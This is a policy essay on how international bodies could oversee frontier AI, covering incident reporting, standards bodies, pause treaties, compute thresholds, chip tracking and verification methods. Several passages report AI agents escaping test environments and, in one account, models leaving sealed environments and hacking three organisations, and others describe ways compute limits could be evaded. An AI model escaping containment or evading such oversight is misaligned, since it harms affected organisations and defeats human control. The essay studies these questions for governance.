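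For AI, aviation's way of learning from mistakes may be more useful than its audits. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

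American officials responded with a confidential reporting system. A pilot or controller who makes a mistake sends a report, analysts remove the names, and everyone in the industry can read the lesson. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention applies a similar principle to official investigations, whose sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

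An AI developer whose agents had escaped from a test could report within days how they escaped. The body would remove the company's name and any details that would help an attacker, then send the rest to other developers and regulators. States would not need to agree on dangerous capabilities to set up such a scheme, and could start with a short list of events to report.

However, this kind of incident reporting fits badly with a body that also lists states. If auditors counted a country's incidents against it, its regulator would have a reason to avoid hearing about them. The FAA faced this problem in 1975, when pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to it because it could take away their licences, so it asked NASA to collect the reports instead. An AI body would need a similar separation between the people who receive reports and those who judge states. Anonymising reports is also harder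 with a handful of frontier developers than with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Even if a report on the Hugging Face break-in had left out the developer's name, everyone would have guessed whose agents were responsible.

### A standards body on the FINRA model

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) explains that he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbroking firms, which fund it. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, examines members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, approves its rules and hears appeals.

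An industry-funded organisation can pay enough to attract people able to test frontier AI models, and it can change its rules without waiting for Congress. Government supervision gives it more authority than a voluntary association would have.

The case of Bernard Madoff shows two of FINRA's weaknesses. FINRA and its predecessor examined Madoff's stockbroking firm for years without discovering his fraud, one of the largest in history. He had served on the predecessor's board, which hurt public confidence. FINRA pointed out that he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside its authority. A body for frontier AI would face the same danger if its mandate covered the models that companies sell but not those they use internally.

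The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet addresses, is a partial precedent for how such a body could become international. It began in 1998 as a Californian non-profit under contract to the US Commerce Department, and the government gave up its supervisory role in October 2016. Engineers, companies, user groups and others now share in its decisions, while governments mainly give advice. The change took eighteen years and involved a system that all its users wanted to keep working.

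Foreign governments could also use an American body's standards without joining it. The EU has a similar arrangement in accounting. Since 2005 it has required listed companies to follow standards written by a private board in London, but each standard becomes EU law only after the EU endorses it. This protects European sovereignty by giving the EU a veto, although the EU does not control the drafting. China would be unlikely to accept even this arrangement with a body whose rules needed an American agency's approval.

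If the body opened its membership, somebody would have to decide who votes. Trager and colleagues discussed reserving seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and weighting votes by the size of each state's economy. They also cited the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members. Ho and colleagues thought a small group of frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first, even though countries left out of the first agreement might be harder to recruit later.

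If each state had one vote, the other members could outvote both countries where most frontier developers work, and those two would soon ignore the body. Requiring consensus among a few frontier states would keep both countries in, but states such as Kenya or Brazil would have to apply rules that others had written. A reasonable compromise would let a wide membership adopt standards by a large majority that had to include the main states hosting frontier developers, and would bar each state from voting on its own audit.

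### What would a certificate attest?

Experts have no agreed test of whether a model is dangerous, so critics can fairly ask what the body would certify. Trager replies that it can start with what governments do. It can verify that a law requires third-party evaluations, even if the evaluators still disagree about the best test. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of the FATF's risk group, recommends criteria based on real-world outcomes, because technical procedures would be obsolete within months. Panels of experts from government and industry would judge whether states and companies met the criteria.

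The FATF also shows that such standards can change quickly. It adopted special recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001, about seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, whereas an ICAO standard takes about two years. The FATF could move this fast because its recommendations were not binding, and many countries then took years to apply them.

An early certificate would therefore mean that a state had a competent regulator, a duty to report incidents and a requirement for outside evaluation. This would be useful to foreign governments, which cannot easily establish as much today. It would not mean that a particular model was safe, but companies would be tempted to advertise it to buyers as if it did.

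### Stopping software at a border

Customs officers cannot stop a downloaded model, but most foreign customers use models that run on a company's servers, and governments have already interrupted access to those. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy information and controls, and restored the service about four weeks later. At one point in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*.

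Individuals can get round such a block by routing their connection through another country. A hospital or bank is unlikely to do this, and businesses matter most to a developer's income. Models that anyone can download are a bigger gap. A member state could forbid its companies to use models from an uncertified country, but it would have to inspect their computers to be sure they were complying.

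The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that export controls on chips have a different weakness, which is that they move capability elsewhere instead of stopping it. Within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. This is a good reason not to expect controls to block a country permanently, but a weaker objection to using them as a temporary penalty, because SMIC was still two generations behind Taiwan's TSMC. China also had the money and engineers to try to build its own chip industry, while a country like Norland could not have built one in nine months.

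### Military models and models that nobody sells

The 2023 design covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. Governments already make similar exceptions in their own laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exclusions for defence and national security across its sample and in the EU's AI Act.

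Under the 2023 definition, the rules would cover a model that a company built for general sale, even if an army later bought it, but not one that the same company trained to order for a defence ministry. Governments could therefore avoid the rules by commissioning models they would otherwise have bought. Trager accepts that the body he proposed in 2026 could not stop secret state programmes, and that stopping them would require tracking chips and inspecting sites.

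A company may also keep its best model for its own research, and an import ban would not affect a model that is never exported. Certifying states rather than products would partly address this. If a host state failed to supervise internal models, members could list it as non-compliant and restrict everything its developers sold. But members would first have to learn of the failure, and the computing provider that might tell them could be the company itself.

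### Laws that nobody applies

Trager regards the adoption of standards as easy to verify because laws are public, but states that adopt standards may not carry them out well. In aviation, Western and Central African states score almost as well as Europe on law but far worse on resolving safety problems. Trager and colleagues reported in 2023 that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations had risen from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but that figure mainly measures laws and institutions. The FATF review that gave the figure also found that countries did much worse at making those laws and institutions work.

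Auditors of AI regulators would therefore have to examine results. They could check how many incidents the regulator had received, how many evaluations it had rejected and whether it had ever delayed a release. They could also compare its incident records with reports from computing providers, researchers and journalists, and ask it to explain any publicly reported incident that was not in its records. These checks would not detect an error that the regulator itself had missed, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

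Deliberate cheating is even harder to address. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that verification can be imperfect as long as the risk of detection and the penalty are high enough to make compliance sensible. This argument is sound for a state that fears the penalty, but it depends on other states being willing to impose it.

### If the largest host state stays out

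Trager wants the United States and China in the body from the start, but considers it worthwhile without them because their companies would follow its rules to keep customers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar case for "middle powers", the states below the two leaders in AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that they want these states to require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets.

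Such conditions could have effects well beyond those markets. A company can switch off a feature for European customers alone, but giving them a separately trained frontier model would mean paying for training twice. If India, Japan and the EU all required evidence of outside evaluation during training, a developer would probably arrange one evaluation and offer the same model everywhere.

But this would depart from the original design, because without the American government there would be no certified American regulator to vouch for American companies. Members would have to examine the companies' evidence themselves, which would require their own testers and access to the models. A developer could refuse both if it was willing to give up sales in member countries. Its choice would depend on the size of their combined market and on how long the members stayed united once the American government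 began offering some of them separate deals.

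## Could an international body inspect or limit AI development?

A body that certifies states depends on national regulators for almost all its information about frontier models. Some researchers want an international body that could inspect data centres itself or stop a training run. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders asked for an organisation that could help slow development. Governments have given international bodies comparable powers only over nuclear material and chemical weapons.

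### An agency with a chip treaty behind it

Belfield's version of an "IAEA for AI", the International AI Agency, would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries to use frontier models, just as the IAEA both spreads nuclear technology and guards against its misuse. It would start gently, by comparing what companies had published with what national evaluators had found, then move on to remote monitoring and later to trial audits of data centres.

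To press states to comply, members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield expected the agency's first members to be American allies, without China, because of the general rivalry, China's objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage.

### A treaty that allows a pause

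*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty under which states could keep building frontier models on certain conditions. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make sure the developer paused. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

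Because of security clearances, each institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept one another's results. An American institute would judge American models, and other members would again have to rely on the host state's word.

The treaty would also need a criterion for "unacceptable". Scholefield and colleagues describe two views on the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests dramatic enough to persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. Because tests are poor at proving that a model lacks an ability, a strict version of that requirement would come close to a ban.

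### A halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed an outright ban and drafted the treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, possibly for decades. Trager and colleagues proposed requiring a licence at that same level in 2023. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Under the treaty, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and could use only methods on an official list.

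Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of a subordinate technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits immediately, but only for thirty days. The proposal would also restrict research, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with less computation. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, states could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a forbidden project, which presumably includes sabotage or force.

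*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a "Compute Pause Button" with the same purpose, using limits built into chips, a global register and production quotas. Supporters of a cap disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals whose absolute limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because, they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

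### A joint laboratory

Other plans would let the most advanced work continue in one shared laboratory. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. Some versions would give the laboratory a monopoly on this work. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, would reserve training runs above 10²³ operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban any run above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve runs above 10²⁴ operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium.

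CERN is a poor name for a laboratory with sole rights to dangerous AI, because CERN publishes its results and has never stopped a member from building its own accelerator. A laboratory with a monopoly would have to guard its models, and governments would have to close down every rival project. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer parallel, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz reports Toby Ord's conclusion that Soviet spies took so much information from the wartime atomic bomb project that key AI ideas would probably leak even from a laboratory with the same security.

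Belfield proposed a milder version, a partnership among the United States, its allies and companies that would begin with a pilot project. It would not require a worldwide ban, but China would probably treat it as a competitor.

### What OpenAI and the scientists asked for

In *Built for broad benefit* (8 June 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and chief scientist, Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts. They wrote that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say what would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how anyone would check it. They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals.

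The two positions are compatible, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. But the proposal requires nothing of OpenAI until governments and other developers agree to it. In July, 1,134 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, and argued that such tools did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

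On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of advanced hacking, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. Developers would at first have to keep frontier models on computers with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight.

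Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the scientists could cite a later discovery by Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts how the company found that several of its models had got out of supposedly sealed environments and hacked three organisations. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He considers such incidents mainly engineering failures, but that is little reason to oppose containment standards, since safety standards in most industries exist to prevent engineering failures. An inspector could also check part of this standard by tracing a building's network connections, which is far easier than judging what a model can do.

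Scientists from "both East and West" made a related request in 2024, in a statement printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They wanted a body that would bring national AI safety authorities together to develop safety rules, eventually audit those rules, and perhaps work on verification later.

| Proposal | Trigger | Powers | Who decides | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
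| Agency and chip agreement | Training above about 10²⁶ operations | Monitoring and audits; members withhold chips | The agency, then the chip-exporting states | Some secrecy, and chips if it fails |
| Conditional treaty | A threshold set by safety institutes | Tests during training; a compulsory pause | A network of national institutes | The right to let a risky run continue |
| Halt | Training above 10²⁴ operations | A ban, chip monitoring and limits on research | The United States and China, each with a veto | Frontier development and unmonitored chip clusters |
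| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | Training above 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations | Sole right to train larger models | The laboratory's members | Frontier work by its own companies |
| Scientists' containment body | Advanced hacking ability | Containment standards and an incident register | Governments, under rules still to be negotiated | Secrecy about serious incidents |

### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

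Most of these plans depend on noticing a large training run that a government or company wants to hide. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. In one day a single chip then performs:

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

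A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, and a run of 10²⁴ needs a hundredth of that.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 years | 293 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 293 days | 3 days |
| 32,500 | 90 days | 22 hours |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |

Newer chips reduce the number needed. Nvidia's B200 is rated at about 2,250 trillion operations a second, so roughly 14,300 of them would finish the larger run in 90 days.

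Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 32,500 H100s draws roughly 33 megawatts, well above that threshold. With 1,000 chips, the coolers on the roof look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

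A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide, at least for an owner who makes no special effort. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought the upper end would be difficult. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would be harder to enforce, because 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could exceed it within a month. This is why Scher and colleagues would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

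The higher limit also becomes harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After about thirteen months at that rate, 10,000 H100s could achieve in 90 days what had previously required 32,500 running for the same period.

### Counting chips and watching buildings

New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print these processors, and three firms produce the special memory the processors need. Belfield thought a register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

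Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work, some thirty times the number of H100s in the 90-day example. The missing chips probably belong to many small owners, but an inspector could not be sure of that.

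Smuggling adds to the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that in December 2025 American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips within eight months. Scher and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, which would make that around 5,000 chips. Those chips would need more than a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, but less than a week to perform 10²⁴.

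Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but they do not show what causes it. The load could come from cryptocurrency mining, for example. American officials have identified 137 mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as AI training. Inspectors inside the building could check the chips' serial numbers, but they could not easily determine what the chips were computing.

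### Finding out what the chips are doing

To bill customers, companies that rent out computing power already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. In tests on ten types of model, software used such data to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job among several providers, and the records leave out companies that own their data centres, as the largest developers often do.

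Chips could record and report data about their own use. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but Nvidia built its counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Another design would give each chip an allowance of operations that runs down with use, so that the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to spread them widely. If they had begun in December 2026, secure chips would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips would still lack the feature. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off another country's data centres, which few governments would accept.

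A developer could instead declare its training runs and let others check the declaration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world:

1. The inspectors' equipment records all traffic in and out and turns it into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data.
2. It stamps each hash with the time.
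3. The developer declares what work its computers did.
4. If the inspectors ask, the developer must show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic.

The codes themselves reveal almost nothing about the model, but a full check may require repeating part of the work, which requires access to the data and the program. The method also does not cover data centres that the inspectors do not know about.

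Limits on research are harder still to check, because a better training method can begin as a few pages of notes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a limit on computation alone would still let developers progress through better data and algorithms. To check limits on research, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Monitoring a group that small is conceivable, but it would require governments to watch scientists who had done nothing wrong.

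Evaluators inside a company are the only ones on this list who examine the model's abilities directly. They can test it before release and ask staff about the results, but they can miss abilities that their tests fail to bring out, and they see only what the company and its government allow. In 2026 the Trump administration temporarily stopped American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA. If a close ally can lose its access this way, an international inspectorate would need a right of entry written into a treaty.

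The table compares how ready the methods were in 2026 and what they would expose. The readiness entries are based mainly on Ansari's ratings and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Usable now, but no global register exists | Who buys how many chips |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for large sites | Location and electricity use |
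| On-site inspection | Established in export control | Size and layout of the data centre, and the chips in it |
| Reports from cloud providers | Usable now if providers and customers cooperate | Customers' identities and the scale of their projects |
| Features built into chips | Years of development left | Location and amount of use, but little about the model |
| Checks of declared training runs | Research stage | Possibly samples of data and code |
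| Evaluators inside companies | In use, by agreement with developers | Potentially the model itself and the methods behind it |

The methods available in 2026 can show roughly how much computing power a country has and where most of it is. The methods that would show whether a state was using that computing power lawfully are either unfinished or very intrusive. Ansari similarly concluded that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. He argued that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so the tools should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering leaves traces.

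### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually begin by pointing out that software, unlike plutonium, can be copied. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models that anyone could download. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a commercial model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An inspectorate that monitored large data centres might prevent a dangerous model from being built, but it would not detect this kind of copying or modification, and it could not recall a model after release.

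Private companies also lead in AI, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. An inspector who learns a trade secret can seriously harm a developer even when national security is not at risk. This objection has blocked inspections before. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The treaty still has no inspectors.

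Perhaps the most fundamental difference is that AI capability has no stable unit of measurement. An inspector would have to count chips and computing operations instead, and better training methods gradually increase what can be done with an old chip, even as newer chips overtake it.

Belfield replies that critics look at the finished model when they should look at how companies make it. He compares training frontier models to enriching uranium, and finds the chip industry easier to control. The items on the main list of nuclear export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. A state also can't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because a developer with old chips soon falls behind.

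He also points out that the IAEA began weakly. Its first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for comprehensive inspections came more than a decade later. This is a fair response to those who dismiss an AI agency because its first powers would be slight. But an AI agency may have less time to gain stronger ones, because AI development is becoming three times easier every year, which was not true of uranium enrichment while governments negotiated. Ansari also warns that chip production may spread to more countries before secure chips are ready.

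Hatz, who reviewed the whole debate, argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI. On the evidence here, the comparison is good for the chips and data centres behind the largest training runs, so it supports an agency that inspects large sites. But it is a poor guide to models once they exist, and gives no reason to think that such an agency could control what people do with a downloaded model.

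### Could anyone check a pact with China?

Sceptics argue that a treaty to limit AI would bind the United States and leave China free to cheat. China's government controls its airspace and power companies, so outsiders could not fly over a suspected site or read its electricity meter without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten report about 1.12 million frontier chips in China that Epoch AI could not match to an owner. China also makes some of its own chips, which foreign sales records do not cover.

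Chinese officials could make the same argument with more force, because the United States has far more computing power among which to hide a forbidden run. American data centres hold roughly three quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters, against about 15 per cent in China, according to figures that Gomes cites. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is concealing chips, so they propose that both use their own intelligence services, as well as the treaty's inspectors, to search for hidden sites.

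Cold War practice gives some support to monitoring a treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors, so the first agreements to limit nuclear missiles, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence that neither side needed permission to gather. But missile silos are easier to recognise from above than racks of chips. Satellites would be enough for a treaty that banned only the very largest training runs, if both governments could tolerate some doubt. They could not verify compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which would require inspectors in thousands of buildings in both countries.

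Another reply is that the threat of sabotage could replace trust. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggest that rival powers may hold back from a bid for superintelligence because each can attack the other's data centres, a situation they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". This requires each side to know when the other is close to superintelligence, which is the same detection problem, and a mistaken attack could start a war. Attacks can also disrupt inspections, as in Iran, where the June 2025 attacks on the nuclear programme halted them and the IAEA has had little access since.

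Even perfect detection would leave little time to act. If a state expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until September 2026, 15 months later.

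## What may the existing international bodies for AI do?

Since 2023, governments have given limited jobs to new and existing organisations. Some assess evidence or compare test methods, and others write voluntary standards. The United States and China have also agreed on a channel to warn each other of incidents. No worldwide body may enter an AI developer's premises or order the developer to stop training a model.

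### The UN's panel and its yearly dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, and *AI explained*, a page from the UN information centre UNRIC, describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

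Under the resolution, the Panel is to synthesise existing research on non-military AI in reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It may therefore warn governments about a danger but not tell them which law to pass. It has no right to demand a company's documents or test its models.

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to a United Nations press release (2026), the Panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The first full report is due in 2027. The Panel can also work faster than this yearly cycle, and it published a brief on AI agents about two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the Panel had to rely on what the companies and METR chose to publish.

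Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a separate expert review for which Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The review and the Panel cover much of the same research. The Panel's main advantage is political, since governments from every region voted to appoint it, whereas the older review grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023.

Resolution 79/325 also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. It lets every UN member discuss the Panel's findings, but it cannot bind any member.

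The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation, but the meeting was only a briefing.

### The institutes that test models

Most officials who test frontier models work for national governments. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In November 2024, these two and their counterparts from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union founded a network in San Francisco, without China.

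In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety". Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, argues in Perfil that the American institute had by then moved from safety towards national security and competitiveness.

The network rests on a mission statement, which creates no legal duties. Its main products are joint tests:

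- In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran Llama 3.1 405B through the same tasks to see how small differences in method changed the results.
- In the second, members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, and found safeguards somewhat weaker outside English.
- In the third, which they reported in July 2025, they tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

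This slow, useful work aims to get two laboratories to reach the same result, a problem that battery regulators solved with a test manual. But the testers needed no access to anything secret in the first two exercises, because Meta, Mistral and Google had already published the parameters of the models.

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under agreements that did not cover the rest of the network. Even this access to unreleased models depends on the host state, which cut it off for a time in 2026.

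### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya among the signatories. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Neither group includes the United States or any EU country. China now counts 38 founding members.

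*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a regional communications body to which several WAICO members belong, is more specific. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

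According to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* ("The World AI Cooperation Organization will focus on three areas of work"), a July report by the Chinese state news agency (Sun and Zhou, 2026), WAICO's priority is to help developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. Membership will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on any country's AI development or stop it from working with others. Kenya, for example, belongs to both WAICO and the institutes' network.

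None of these official descriptions mentions inspections, access to models or penalties. WAICO and the IAEA both offer their members technology, but only the IAEA requires most of its members to accept inspectors. This difference helps explain why 38 governments signed up to WAICO so quickly.

Ramos sees WAICO as a bid by China to write AI's rules for everyone else. She notes that the founding members all take part in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, although Brazil declined to join it formally in 2024. Her reading is plausible, because a standard that Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan adopted would matter to any company that wanted to sell there, but it is too early to test. China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement to establish WAICO, on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later, a foreign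 ministry spokesman was still talking about getting the organisation started, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

### A warning channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. The two sides held their first dialogue on AI during the same round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

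Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in the dialogue due by November (AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still uses "artificial intelligence".

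Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not define an incident or name the agencies that would run the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) added that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify what information each side would share.

Governments settled such details for nuclear accidents in 1986, within five months of Chernobyl. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident lists the facilities it covers. It requires a warning when a radioactive release may affect safety in another state, and it specifies what the warning must contain, including the time, place and likely cause.

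Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* differed over the equivalent trigger for AI. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

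Triolo also points out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then need technical staff to handle the reports. Without that requirement, a government could learn from the news that an AI system had escaped, at the same time as its rival did.

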